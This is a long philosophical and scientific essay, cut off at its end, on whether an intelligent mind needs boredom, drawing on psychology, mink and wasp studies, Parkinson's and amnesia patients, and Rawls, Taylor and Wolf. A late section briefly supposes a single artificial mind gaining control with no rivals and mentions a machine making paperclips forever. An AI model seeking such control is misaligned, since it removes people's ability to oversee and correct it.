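# Boredom and intelligence: whether a mind needs boredom, and what a mind without it would do

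## What boredom is and three claims about minds that lack it

Boredom is the unpleasant state of wanting mental engagement that one's current activity doesn't provide. It pushes people to do something else. Psychologists long regarded it as trivial, but over the past few decades they have come to study it as one of the ways people regulate their own thinking. Philosophers and writers on artificial intelligence have argued over whether a mind needs boredom at all. Some hold that no creature could be intelligent without it, because nothing would ever make such a creature stop the one narrow thing it was doing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on decision theory and artificial intelligence, disagrees. He thinks an able mind could do perfectly well without boredom, but that a future without it would have lost most of what makes a future worth having.

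The word "boredom" covers several things, and a mind could have some of them without the others. Either view is therefore hard to judge until we settle which of them the imagined mind lacks.

Psychologists distinguish the passing state of boredom from boredom proneness, a lasting disposition to become bored often and in many situations. They usually measure proneness with a questionnaire. *The Good of Boredom*, by the philosopher Andreas Elpidorou, reviews many studies in which high scores were correlated with depression, anxiety, aggression, poor grades and problem gambling. Because these findings are correlations and concern the disposition, they are weak evidence about the state in people who are only occasionally bored. A person who is rarely bored is also not an example of a mind without boredom, since wide interests or good luck may keep the state away while the capacity for it remains.

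The feeling is also distinct from the behaviour that usually follows it. Bored people describe restlessness, wandering thoughts, a sense that time has slowed and a strong wish to be doing something else, often without knowing what. Usually they then switch tasks, leave or daydream. But the psychologist James Danckert and Elpidorou point out in *In search of boredom* (2023) that people very prone to boredom often feel the urge to do something else and fail to act on it. Many people also drop a task that hasn't bored them, because they are hungry or have worked out that another task is more rewarding. Functional boredom is a useful separate term for any mechanism that moves an agent off an unrewarding or exhausted activity, whether or not the agent feels anything. A timer that halts a computer's search after an hour without progress is one example. Boredom also differs from apathy. An apathetic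 person does not want to be doing anything in particular, while a bored person badly wants to, so a mind without boredom need not be listless.

### A preferred level of engagement

Most recent theories define boredom by what it does. On these functional accounts, a person is bored when the situation makes poor use of their attention or ability, and the discomfort prompts a change. The theories differ over what the discomfort tracks. Danckert and Elpidorou argue that lack of novelty doesn't explain it, since regular family meals need not be dull, while a conversation in an unfamiliar language is new throughout and soon becomes tedious. Failing attention isn't a full explanation either, because drone operators have to attend closely and still report boredom. In one experiment with a long attention test, people's initial boredom was unrelated to their early mistakes. After the first block, mistakes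 seemed to cause boredom, and later still boredom was associated with the mistakes that followed, so cause and effect apparently ran in both directions.

Danckert and Elpidorou propose instead that people have a preferred range of mental engagement and that boredom is one signal that they have left it. Elpidorou's later book chapter, *Boredom as Cognitive Allostasis*, lists the parts that any such regulating system must have. A household thermostat has all of them: a setting, a thermometer, something that compares the two, and a furnace.

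Suppose a clerk is checking invoices. She expects the work to occupy her to some degree, and this expectation sets the range for her engagement. As she works, she tracks how much it actually occupies her, mostly without thinking about it. By the fortieth invoice, there is a gap between the expected and actual levels, which she feels as boredom. The feeling prompts her to correct the gap. She may turn the job into a race against the clock, let her mind wander to the weekend, or phone someone. If her engagement returns to the range, the boredom stops.

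A thermostat is too simple a model because the clerk can see boredom coming and put the radio on before she starts, and because her range can shift with experience. Physiologists call this kind of anticipatory, adjustable regulation allostasis. Trudel, Risko and colleagues use it to explain boredom proneness in *Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point* (2025): if experience has pushed the range too high or made it too narrow, hardly anything in ordinary life falls inside it, and the person is bored nearly everywhere.

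The range has an upper limit as well as a lower one. Trudel and colleagues present a theory without new data and base this point on two earlier experiments. In one, people played rock, paper, scissors against a computer set to let them win every round or lose every round, and those who felt most or least in control were the most bored. In the other, Westgate and Wilson varied the difficulty of a simulated air-traffic-control task and found that boredom was highest when the task was easiest or hardest. Trudel and colleagues concede that neither experiment measured engagement itself. The results fit their theory, but a theory that trivial and hopeless tasks bore people because both seem pointless would predict much the same results.

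The regulatory account helps with the question of minds without boredom because its parts are separable. A mind might have no preferred range of engagement, so no activity could fall short of it. It might have a preferred range but fail to monitor whether its engagement is within it. Or the whole loop might run, including the correction, without any discomfort, in which case the clerk would put the invoices aside at the usual moment and feel nothing. People tend to describe all of these as minds that cannot be bored, though they would behave quite differently.

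### The value of looking elsewhere

A second functional account starts from a problem faced by anyone who chooses repeatedly, which is when to exploit and when to explore. Exploitation means repeating the best option one knows, such as going back to a favourite restaurant. Exploration means trying options whose payoff one does not know, such as the new place across the road. Even a bad meal there has some use, because it helps to settle where to eat for years to come. The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do, by its own goals, if it learns something before acting.

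Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, treat boredom as the felt counterpart of this quantity. Staying with a task has an opportunity cost, namely whatever one could have had by doing something else, and part of what one forgoes is information. Boredom, they propose, tracks the value of exploring elsewhere, and it grows with time on a task because that value grows. (Mental fatigue, on the same theory, tracks the value of pausing to go over what one already knows.)

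Their simplest illustration has two options. One always gives one point. The other's reward starts at zero and is equally likely to rise or fall by a point each turn, whether or not it is chosen. At first, a simulated agent takes the sure point each time. Its best guess of the other option's reward stays at zero but becomes less certain the longer the agent stays away. After enough turns, it is worth giving up a point to try the other option once. If that option now gives more than the sure one, the agent switches to it. Otherwise, the agent goes back, having lost very little. The agent's apparent restlessness comes entirely from the other option changing unobserved; with fixed rewards, its uncertainty would not have grown.

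The account explains why people are bored both by tasks they have mastered and by tasks they can't understand, since they learn nothing from either. It also implies that bored people should explore more, which Geana and colleagues tested in three experiments in 2016. Agrawal and colleagues describe these experiments and report the direction of each result but not its size.

In the first experiment, people saw a series of numbers between 0 and 100 and had to predict the next one. For some, the numbers clustered around a fixed average, giving them a pattern to learn. For others, every number was equally likely. A third condition made the task trivial by revealing the number before the guess. Participants rated their boredom throughout, and the ratings rose as they gained less information. In the second experiment, people could switch freely among the three versions. They spent most of their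 time on the one with a learnable pattern, in effect giving up money to learn, since the trivial version paid the most.

The third is the most direct test. People played a game in which they repeatedly chose between two options with uncertain payoffs. They knew another task would follow, and the experimenters varied how interesting that task was. Those who expected the more interesting task found the game more boring, and people who rated the game more boring also explored more while playing it. Since the experimenters controlled the expectation, it probably caused the difference in boredom, but the link from boredom to exploration is only a correlation. The result is odd because nobody could leave early for the better task, so it gave them no reason to play differently. An agent that only calculated the value of exploring inside the game would have ignored what came next. Human boredom seems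 cruder than that calculation, since it responds to attractive alternatives even when they are out of reach.

Danckert and Elpidorou report two more experiments that support the same conclusion. In one, researchers left one group of people alone in a bare room with only their thoughts, and another group in a room with things to do, including a half-finished Lego puzzle, that they were forbidden to touch. The second group was more bored. In the other experiment, people sat in an empty room with a device that gave electric shocks. They had already felt the shock and said they would pay to avoid another, yet many of them chose to shock themselves. In follow-up studies, researchers made some people bored and others sad, and the bored people shocked themselves more often. Boredom is therefore much better at getting people to do something different than at directing them to something better.

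Danckert and Elpidorou do not think that opportunity cost can fully explain boredom. Feelings of effort and fatigue also signal that the opportunity cost of carrying on is rising, and neither is the same as boredom. People also keep working on their tax returns however attractive the alternatives are. These objections count against equating boredom with opportunity cost. They do not rule out the weaker claim that an agent can work out when to look elsewhere by computing opportunity cost, as the simulated agent did, without feeling anything.

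### The comparison with pain

The best-known argument that people are better off with boredom than without it compares boredom to pain. In *The quiet alarm* (2015), Elpidorou describes Edward H. Gibson, an American vaudeville performer of the 1920s who invited audience members to stick fifty or sixty pins into him, up to the heads. Gibson had apparently never felt any pain except headaches. He once burned himself on a hot stove and noticed only because of the smell. Pain is unpleasant, but the ability to feel it keeps people alive. People born without that ability suffer fractures and burns without noticing, and often die young.

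Elpidorou thinks the same of boredom. Someone who couldn't get bored would still encounter dull situations, just as Gibson still encountered hot stoves. They could hear the same lecture over and over without getting bored. In the more academic version of the argument, Elpidorou claims that without boredom we would neither notice that a situation was unsatisfying nor do anything to get out of it.

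This has some force as an argument for keeping the capacity for boredom, rather than for being bored. A discussion on the web forum LessWrong, *against against boredom*, makes a related point about plans to edit boredom out of people: one can spare them boredom by giving them interesting things to do, just as one can spare them pain by removing what hurts them and leaving their nerves alone.

The comparison with pain is weaker as a proof that nobody could manage without boredom. Doctors have recorded what happens to patients who don't feel pain, but Elpidorou offers no such patients for boredom and asks the reader to imagine the life instead. Boredom may also have substitutes. In his later chapter, Elpidorou describes it as one of a family of states that regulate engagement, along with frustration, fatigue and stress, and a person who lost one of them would not necessarily be helpless with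 the others still working. Gibson did learn about the stove by smell, but far too late, and a quicker substitute for pain would have served him better. A person can presumably also work out, without any discomfort, that a fourth hearing of a lecture will teach them nothing. Elpidorou could answer that working this out is not the same as caring about it, and in human beings he may well be right.

A deeper difference is that a burn damages the hand whether or not its owner feels it, while boredom, on Elpidorou's account, arises from a gap between the stimulation a person wants and the stimulation on offer. Without the want there is no gap, and it is no longer clear what harm goes unnoticed. So the comparison with pain works well for a human who keeps the usual wants and loses only the feeling of boredom, but badly for a mind that never wanted variety, unless some things are worth avoiding no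 matter what a mind wants. Elpidorou seems to think so, since he writes that some situations should bore us. But that is a claim about what makes a life good, and evidence from pain-insensitive patients cannot establish it.

### Means, ends and an ideal chooser

Whether a mind needs boredom therefore depends partly on whether boredom is a means or an end. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky explains the distinction with a man whose sister has pneumonia. He wants to give her penicillin only because he expects it to cure her, so penicillin has instrumental value for him. Her life is a terminal value because he wants it for its own sake.

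The same essay describes an idealized agent, usually called an expected-utility maximizer. For each action open to it, the agent scores every possible outcome by its own goals, weights each score by how likely the outcome is, and adds up the results. Then it takes the action with the highest total. If the sister has a 90% chance of living with penicillin and a 30% chance without it, and her life is all that counts, the agent gives her the penicillin. Yudkowsky says nobody could build a practical machine that follows this procedure literally. The idealization is useful because it separates things that are mixed together in human psychology. The agent drops an activity only when another scores higher. The procedure doesn't involve restlessness, and the agent's goals could be anything, including goals to which variety makes no difference.

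Human boredom may have evolved because restless ancestors found more food and left more children, but people today want variety for its own sake. This is the main reason Yudkowsky, in *Value is Fragile* (2009), denies that boredom is universal among minds. He regards the human desire for steady novelty as one particular algorithm that evolution happened to produce. Most possible expected-utility maximizers, he argues, would explore for as long as exploring was useful and then spend nearly all their time on the best option they had found.

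### Three claims

People who say that a mind needs boredom may be making any of three claims, and they often slide between them.

The competence claim is that boredom is necessary for intelligence, meaning that no mind could be good at achieving a wide range of goals without it. The fixation claim is that a mind without boredom would keep doing one narrow activity indefinitely, even if the activity yielded nothing new and alternatives were open. The value claim is that a mind without boredom is not worth creating, however able it is and however it spends its time.

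The competence claim is ambiguous because boredom has two senses. If the claim is about functional boredom, it is close to a truism, since an agent with no mechanism for leaving a fruitless activity will do badly at most things. The more interesting version says that the mechanism has to be the unpleasant feeling that people have. The experiments on ordinary boredom do not support that version, because they show how the feeling works in people, and researchers cannot easily switch it off for comparison.

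Each claim could be true even if the others were false. For example, minds without boredom might drop every task at the first noise or pang of hunger and never learn which tasks were worth dropping. Their lack of boredom would then make them incompetent, but they would not fixate, and people might still be glad to have made them, just as people enjoy having a dog that is cheerful but not very clever.

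In another possible case, every mind without boredom settles permanently on a single activity and does it well. One such mind learns everything about running a city's water supply, then runs it the same way forever, contentedly and without mistakes. It is fixated, because it has nothing left to learn and could be doing other things. Yet it could hardly be more competent by its own goals, at least while the rivers and pipes stay the same, and the city has good reason to want it. Someone may object that such a narrow mind is not really intelligent, but that disagreement is no longer about boredom. It is about whether intelligence means achieving one's own goals or being able to do many different things.

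Someone can also accept the value claim without the other two. A mind without boredom might be able to do anything a person can, and might move among thousands of activities because its goals required all of them. A critic could still say that it was not worth creating, because it did not care about this variety and would give it all up as soon as a single activity served its goals better.

The usual argument that a mind needs boredom starts from the fixation claim and ends at the competence claim: without boredom a mind would never move on, and a mind that never moves on is not intelligent. This needs two further premises. The first is that only boredom can get a mind to leave an exhausted activity, but the expected-utility maximizer is a counterexample, at least in principle. The second is that staying with an activity that has nothing more to teach is always a mistake. That is true for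 an agent that wants to learn, but staying may be the right choice for one that wants what the activity produces.

Yudkowsky rejects the competence claim. He accepts something close to the fixation claim for most maximizers, though he thinks they repeat themselves because repetition suits their goals, not because they fail to notice the alternatives. He also accepts a form of the value claim. *Value is Fragile* argues that a future optimized for human values with one component missing could lose nearly all its worth, and boredom is one of his examples of such a component. Elsewhere he has ranked boredom with sympathy and consciousness.

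Yudkowsky's form of the value claim differs from the plain one in two ways. First, it concerns minds with the power to shape the whole future, so it does not rule out creating the contented water engineer in a world that other people run. Second, by boredom Yudkowsky means the desire not to do the same thing over and over, while psychologists mean an unpleasant state. Someone who wanted variety and always had plenty of it might never feel bored, but would still have the desire Yudkowsky wants to preserve. That desire might be missing in a creature that suffered boredom and valued variety only as a way to stop the suffering.

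## Animals and patients who seem not to get bored

Nobody has yet identified a mind that certainly lacks boredom, but some animals and patients may. Giant pandas eat bamboo day after day, caged mink walk the same few steps over and over, and some people who take drugs for Parkinson's disease stay up all night taking clocks apart. But they might instead be bored and unable to do anything about it, or too ill to notice that they are repeating themselves. This is especially hard to tell with animals because they can't report how they feel.

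### Inferring boredom without speech

Bored people want stimulation of almost any kind, and Meagher and Mason used this to design a test for boredom in animals (*Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, 2012). A bored animal should take more interest than usual in all kinds of stimuli, including ones it would normally avoid. An apathetic animal should take less interest in all of them, and an animal with anhedonia, the reduced capacity for pleasure that often accompanies depression, should lose interest specifically in rewards.

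Researchers tested 29 young mink on a research farm. For about seven months, sixteen of them had lived in plain wire cages, 75 centimetres long, with a nest box. The other thirteen had the same cage and a tunnel to a second one twice as wide, with running water to wade in, shelves and rubber dog toys. The researchers added new toys every month.

Meagher and Mason then presented ten stimuli and watched each mink's response for five minutes. Four were meant to be unpleasant: a puff of air, the glove used to handle the mink, bobcat urine and the silhouette of an eagle moving overhead. Four others, including a maraca and a peppermint scent, had no obvious meaning for a mink. The last two were meant to be attractive: a moving toothbrush to chase and, for males only, the faeces of a female.

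The mink from plain cages were quicker to touch the stimuli, whether these were pleasant, unpleasant or neither. They also spent longer looking at them and touching them, although when each type was analysed separately, this difference was statistically reliable only for those that were neither. They ate more treats too, but that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for the number of tests. The two groups showed equal fear and ate similar amounts of their ordinary food, so differences in fear or hunger are unlikely to explain the results. This is the pattern expected from boredom and the opposite of the one expected from apathy.

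Two later studies confirmed part of this. Meagher, Campbell and Mason (2017), in *Boredom-like states in mink and their behavioural correlates*, tested 20 males, most of them pairs of brothers, with one raised in a plain cage and the other in a richer one. The brothers from plain cages again spent longer touching the stimuli, but were no quicker to approach them and ate no more treats. Polanco, Meagher and Mason (2021), in *Boredom-like exploratory responses in farmed mink reflect states that are rapidly reduced*, asked whether a dull upbringing makes animals permanently inquisitive. They moved half of 30 males from plain cages to richer ones and retested all 30, typically six days later. The males that had moved now spent less time touching the stimuli, so their earlier interest was probably a passing state.

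These experiments measure how much the animals want stimulation. Meagher and Mason acknowledge that the experiments can't establish that this desire feels bad. A mink with functional boredom but no discomfort would presumably behave the same way.

The wider evidence suggests that animals can get bored, but it is limited. *Bestial boredom* (Burn, 2017) reviews experiments in which rats kept in darkness pressed a lever for flashes of light, which rats normally avoid. They pressed it more the longer the darkness lasted. Other rats ate only their favourite food for three days and then, given a choice, picked something they liked less. Some picked a food they associated with sickness. Burn also describes Alex, an African grey parrot trained to name and count objects. After many repetitions, he would start giving nonsensical answers, stare at the ceiling and ask to go back to his cage.

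Observers can easily read too much into a story like Alex's, and controlled tests of boredom during a task have barely begun. In *Rat boredom-like behaviour in a monotonous versus a varied foraging task* (2025), Burn, Ng and Parker had 20 rats dig for buried food in ten two-minute trials. Each rat did this once with the same flavour, digging material and markers throughout, and once with these changing every trial. Towards the end of the unchanging version, the rats touched or pushed the box they associated with going home about 3.4 times a minute, compared with 2.3 in the varied version. No other measure differed reliably between the two. Three rats jumped out of the arena, all during the varied version. The rats may have been too anxious about being alone for boredom to matter much, or twenty minutes may have been too short.

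Burn's account also explains why the panda is a poor example of a mind without boredom. Eating bamboo looks monotonous, but it matters to the panda, which approaches the bamboo and doesn't look for something else to do. An animal that is content with one repetitive activity may still get bored in an empty enclosure. Testing this would mean taking the bamboo away, or leaving the panda with only an equally repetitive activity that it had no reason to want.

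### Pacing and lying still

Caged animals pace more in barren cages, which indifference to monotony wouldn't explain, even though an animal that paces all morning can look as if it doesn't mind repetition. Biologists call repeated movements with no obvious purpose stereotypic behaviour. Meagher and colleagues saw it in 7% of their observations of mink in plain cages and 0.9% of those in richer ones. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (2025) cites many other studies in which more complex cages reduced pacing in mink.

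Pacing is therefore often a sign that an animal lacks something, though not necessarily variety. According to Burn, some abnormal behaviour results from a specific frustration, such as a poor diet or having nowhere suitable to nest. Other animals go on pacing out of habit, or because long deprivation has damaged their brains, and by then the behaviour may no longer change with their surroundings.

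Researchers have also suggested that boredom causes pacing, or that pacing relieves boredom by providing stimulation. At first, the mink seemed to support the second idea, since those that paced most showed the least interest in some of the stimuli. But Meagher and colleagues did not replicate this result, and when Polanco and colleagues pooled the data on all 79 mink from the three studies, they found no significant link between pacing and interest in stimuli. So an observer can't tell from pacing whether a mink is bored. Burn suggests a better test. If boredom causes the pacing, almost any new stimulation should reduce it, even something unpleasant. A mink that paces because it lacks a nest would presumably continue until it got one.

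Stillness is just as hard to interpret. In the first mink study, animals in plain cages spent more time lying still with their eyes open, and there were hints that those that did so most were also the most interested in the stimuli. That would make sense if lying awake were a sign of boredom in mink, as staring into space can be in people. But the mink that Polanco and colleagues moved to richer cages lay awake more than before, and the pooled data again showed no link between lying awake and interest in the stimuli. Meagher and Mason mention an earlier case in which researchers called the same piglets bored in one paper and apathetic in another, largely because of the same inactivity.

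Some animals may really stop being bored. Burn thinks that long and severe deprivation can turn boredom into apathy, as it can in human prisoners. But we can learn little from an apathetic animal about a capable mind without boredom, because that mind would still pursue its goals.

### The wasp at its burrow

The best-known animal that supposedly can't stop repeating itself is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The female paralyses a cricket to feed her young and drags it to the entrance of her burrow. She leaves it there, goes inside, apparently to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. In the version that the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, this happened forty times in a row, and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. The cognitive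 scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mechanical behaviour, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett kept returning to the story over thirty years.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. The forty repetitions come from an 1879 report by the French naturalist Henri Fabre. In one colony, every wasp he tried behaved that way. In a second, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three attempts, and in a third place he found persistent ones again. Wooldridge probably took the story from a popular biology book, but he left out its report, in the same paragraph, that an American wasp had broken out of the loop.

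Later researchers' results varied widely. George and Elizabeth Peckham moved one wasp's grasshopper four times, and on her fifth return she dragged it in. Gerard Baerends got up to twenty repetitions from a related species that hunts caterpillars, while Walter Teschner got no more than three or four from another. In the most systematic test, which Jane Brockmann published in 1985, 31 wasps had their prey moved up to fifteen times. Twelve repeated the visit every time, ten eventually skipped it, five gave up looking for their prey and four failed to finish for other reasons.

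The visit is also useful. Some wasps turn round inside the burrow so that they come out head first and can grab the prey. They can't skip the visit without learning another way to turn. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey each time kept it from getting stuck in the tunnel. The same insects can be flexible in other tasks. Baerends found that his wasps looked after several nests at once, inspected each one and remembered, sometimes until the next day, how many more caterpillars that nest needed.

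Keijzer corrected the claim that these wasps always repeat themselves endlessly, although more than a third of Brockmann's wasps continued to the end. The wasps that stopped weren't necessarily bored, since their response may simply have weakened with repetition. Unlike the mink experiments, none of these experiments tested whether the animals wanted more stimulation in general.

Even the most stubborn wasp gives only weak support to the fixation claim. When nobody interferes, she digs, hunts, stocks the nest, lays an egg and moves on, because finishing each step leads to the next. She gets stuck only when an experimenter keeps undoing the same step. A creature without boredom could lead quite a varied life this way. But it would be much worse at handling situations outside its routine, which supports the competence claim only in its functional sense.

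### Whether competition would preserve boredom

Insects seem to manage with routines while parrots and dogs do badly with nothing to do, possibly for evolutionary reasons. One critic of *Value is Fragile* uses this contrast to argue that Yudkowsky's evolutionary account of boredom may explain how a mind could come to lack boredom, but not how such a mind would survive among rivals that had it.

The critic divides animals into two groups. Spiders, sea urchins, molluscs, most fish and perhaps alligators lead very monotonous lives and seem not to mind. Parrots, dogs, cats and humans suffer from monotony. Animals in the first group tend to be small and short-lived, with small brains and many offspring, and to live in a narrow range of conditions. Such a species can adapt through natural selection, because most of its young die and those with suitable behaviour survive. An animal that lives for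 decades, has few young and moves between environments must adapt by learning, and boredom pushes it to do so.

The critic then extends the argument to artificial minds. As long as intelligent agents compete, they will keep changing one another's environment, so only those that never stop learning will stay powerful, and those will need boredom. The critic concludes that we needn't fear a world ruled by a machine that makes paperclips forever, provided that competition continues.

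Burn independently proposes something similar about animals. She expects boredom to be most common in generalist species, because it could drive omnivores to try new foods while familiar ones are plentiful, or adolescents to leave home and find new territory. Species that innovate more do tend to be more attracted to novelty, but when she wrote, nobody had compared signs of boredom across many species while accounting for shared ancestry.

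The brain systems that control arousal are similar in mammals, birds and reptiles, so parrots, dogs and humans may all have inherited boredom from the same distant ancestor. If so, they are a single example of its evolution. Octopuses would be a more independent example, since their brains evolved separately from ours. They explore a great deal and are drawn to new objects, and some researchers have tentatively cited boredom as a reason to give captive ones things to do, although the critic lists molluscs, the group that includes octopuses, among the animals that don't get bored. Most octopuses die within a year or two, so if they do get bored, boredom doesn't require a long life.

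A bigger problem is that the critic counts an animal as not minding boredom largely because it doesn't move much. By that rule, a mink lying awake in a bare cage would count as content, although it might be the first to investigate a puff of air. An alligator on a riverbank may be saving energy, resting or bored, and watching it won't show which. To find out, one would need to keep some alligators in dull conditions and others in varied ones, then compare their interest in new stimuli, as Meagher and Mason did with mink.

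If the sorting is right anyway, it shows that competition in a changing world favours animals that leave an activity when it no longer benefits them. Agrawal and colleagues' simulated agent did that by arithmetic, without any discomfort. Competition favours the behaviour however a mind produces it, so the argument supports functional boredom at most. It gives no reason for a mind to keep wanting novelty that is no longer useful, which is the part of human boredom that Yudkowsky thinks most minds would lack. Exploring takes time and carries risks, so a rival that explored only when it was useful would tend to do better than one that craved novelty for its own sake.

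The argument also depends on the competition never ending. Birds have many times lost the ability to fly on islands without predators, because wings take a lot of energy and the birds no longer needed them to escape. Boredom could disappear in the same way once one agent had defeated its rivals, or they had all agreed to stop competing. The critic accepts this condition and concludes that we should keep the competition going. But Yudkowsky worries about the case in which a single artificial mind gains control and has no rivals left. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether competition will last.

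### Patients who go on repeating

Patients are better evidence than wasps because they can describe what repetition is like for them. They fall into distinct groups, because people can stop avoiding repetition for different reasons.

Punding may be the closest thing to a simple absence of boredom. The psychiatrist Gösta Rylander took the word from Swedish users of stimulant drugs in the early 1970s. People who are punding spend hours sorting, arranging or dismantling things for no useful purpose. They may take a radio apart or rearrange the same papers all night, forgetting to eat or sleep. Unlike many of the intense interests found in autism, punding usually doesn't build knowledge or skill. Doctors later noticed the same behaviour in people with Parkinson's disease who were taking drugs to replace or imitate dopamine, a chemical messenger that the disease depletes.

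Estimates of how common punding is vary widely. Evans and colleagues (2004), in *Punding in Parkinson's disease*, interviewed the 50 patients on higher doses out of 123 at one clinic and found that 17 were punding, or 14% of the 123. Miyasaki and colleagues (2007), in *Punding prevalence in Parkinson's disease*, found it in only 1.4% of nearly 300 patients. Dose probably explains part of the difference, since the 17 patients in the first study were taking very large amounts, often more than their doctors had prescribed. Reducing the dose often helps, although the evidence comes mostly from individual cases.

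The patients in the earlier study knew their behavior was disruptive and unproductive, yet they became irritable when their families tried to interrupt it. One plausible explanation is that dopamine helps to mark things as worth pursuing, and that the drugs keep marking the next screw or sheet of paper that way. The patient then never feels under-engaged, so the activity doesn't become boring. The effect is narrow, because someone who gets upset when led away from the workbench still wants to be engaged and may well be bored by everything else. Punding shows that a person who no longer loses interest in an activity can become fixated on it. But the drugs probably also make the activity more attractive, so these cases don't show what losing boredom alone would do.

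Craving is easier to recognise in people who compulsively stimulate their own brains. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that rats would press a lever to send electric pulses to certain parts of their brains, and Olds later reported that some rats pressed it about two thousand times an hour for a day or more. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode deep in her brain to relieve chronic pain. She could adjust the current herself, and came to do so throughout the day, neglecting her family and hygiene and developing an open sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her family to keep the device from her, then soon demanded it back.

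Cases like hers are too rare to give a meaningful rate. Her pleas to her family suggest that she could see, at least some of the time, that she would be better off doing something else. We can't tell whether she also felt bored, but if she did, the craving overrode it. An agent may detect that an activity is no longer worthwhile and still be unable to stop. Functional boredom therefore has to include both a signal that the activity should end and enough influence over behaviour to end it.

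Severe amnesia is a different case, because the patient may not know that anything is being repeated. In 1953, a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, known to researchers as H.M., to treat his epilepsy. His seizures became less severe, but from then until his death in 2008 he could not form lasting memories of what happened to him. Scoville and Milner reported in *Loss of recent memory after bilateral hippocampal lesions* (1957) that he would do the same jigsaw puzzles day after day and read the same magazines again and again without finding them familiar.

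Molaison lacked the memory of earlier readings that would have made the magazine dull. He could have wanted novelty as much as anyone, so his rereading doesn't suggest that he had stopped minding repetition. He is therefore a poor model for the mind that Yudkowsky imagines, which could remember every repetition and still choose another one.

Even without this kind of memory, people can lose some interest in repeating an experience. In *What causes humans to begin and end a meal?* (1998), Rozin and colleagues offered two amnesic patients a second lunch shortly after their first. Both ate it, and they usually started on a third. But when Higgs and colleagues tested two such patients in *Sensory-specific satiety is intact in amnesics who eat multiple meals* (2008), the patients found a food they had just eaten less pleasant than other foods, as people without amnesia do. The effect was short-lived,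 and the study covered only two patients and only food, but it means that a mind with no memory of its past activities could have some protection against repeating them.

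## The grass counter and the lifelong specialist

Some people with good memories happily spend their lives on one narrow pursuit. An entomologist may study one family of beetles for forty years, and a pianist may play every day into old age. Most of us admire such people. Philosophers have also invented characters whose lives are just as narrow and contented, but most readers find these characters sad or absurd. Something else must explain the different reactions, and it may have little to do with boredom.

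In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls (1999) imagines an intelligent man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Rawls would first look for some other explanation, such as that the man counts grass to avoid people. But if he really enjoys this and nothing else, and nobody can change him, Rawls accepts that counting grass is good for him. Rawls defines a person's good by the plan of life they would choose after careful thought, knowing all the relevant facts. Such a plan has to start from what the person can enjoy, so a life of music and friendship would be a bad plan for someone who got nothing out of either.

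The philosopher Richard Taylor (1967) uses an older example in *The Meaning of Life*. In Greek myth, the gods make Sisyphus roll a stone up a hill forever, and each time it rolls back down. Taylor supposes that the gods also put a substance in Sisyphus's veins that makes him want to roll stones. He now gets exactly what he wants, but each stone satisfies him only for a moment, and as soon as he reaches the top he is restless to start another.

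Neither man tires of his favourite activity, and the same seems true of people who are punding. But both men may still be capable of boredom. Sisyphus's restlessness at the top of the hill is a lot like boredom, and he would presumably be miserable if the gods took away his stones. The grass counter enjoys only counting grass, so he may find his mathematics dull.

The grass counter would happily count forever, but he stops to do hard mathematics because he needs the money. If such a person is possible, he is a counterexample to the claim that able minds must tire of an activity once they have exhausted it. But Rawls invented him to test a definition, and doesn't explain how anyone could become good at mathematics without ever enjoying it, when most real people would have given up.

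### Contentment, results and worth

Taylor first suggests that Sisyphus's work lacks a result. If the stones stayed at the top and became part of a beautiful and lasting temple, his labour would have a point, even if he hated it. This would also explain why we think better of the entomologist than of the grass counter, since other people can use the entomologist's catalogue but nobody needs the grass counter's numbers.

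But Taylor then argues against this suggestion. Suppose Sisyphus finishes the temple. He can add nothing more and has to look at it for eternity, which Taylor calls "infinite boredom". The desire to go on rolling stones then seems the better of the two. Taylor also thinks it is the only kind of meaning anyone has, because everything people build eventually crumbles. He argues that from a distance, our own lives look much like Sisyphus's. People go to the same offices and shops every day, and raise children who will do the same.

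The finished temple is a weak argument against the importance of results. Sisyphus is bored because he has nothing left to do, and he could fix that by starting another temple or learning to carve. Taylor later argued in *The Meaning of Life (III)* that only creative lives are meaningful, which would exclude Sisyphus's life however much he enjoyed it.

In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, the philosopher Susan Wolf (2007) thinks that a meaningful life requires caring about something worth caring about and engaging with it actively. In her view, loving crosswords and doing them all day doesn't make a life meaningful. Her examples of better pursuits include playing the cello, keeping a garden and writing philosophy. Parmer (2021) explains in *Meaning in Life and Becoming More Fulfilled* that Wolf also applies this to the contented Sisyphus, who has every feeling and attitude that could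 plausibly make a life meaningful. She thinks his life is still meaningless because what he does is pointless and futile.

Parmer denies that it is pointless and ties meaning to how a person's caring grows. A woman who learns that a friend gets anxious at parties starts to watch for the signs, and then to take him somewhere quiet. She now cares about him in more ways than before. On this view, trying to do something well makes a life more meaningful if it requires the person to care more deeply, to care in more ways, or to do more than they have so far. An entomologist who keeps noticing new things about beetles would easily qualify. Parmer accepts the awkward result that someone who already cares enough and does everything well gains no further meaning by carrying on, although their life may already be very meaningful.

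Wolf's explanation doesn't depend on repetition. She prefers gardening to crosswords, even though weeding the same beds every spring teaches an experienced gardener very little and crosswords at least teach people new words. If ecologists needed exact grass counts to measure the effects of drought, Wolf could approve of the counting, although it would be just as monotonous.

One can also agree with Rawls about the grass counter and still object to creating more people like him. Rawls asks what is good for a man who already exists and whom nobody can change. Yudkowsky's claim about the value of boredom concerns what kinds of minds should exist in future, and anyone deciding that has other options.

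### What counts as doing the same thing

Yudkowsky separates the two lives by asking whether the person is still learning. He suggests that an activity is repetitive when the person no longer gains new insights from it.

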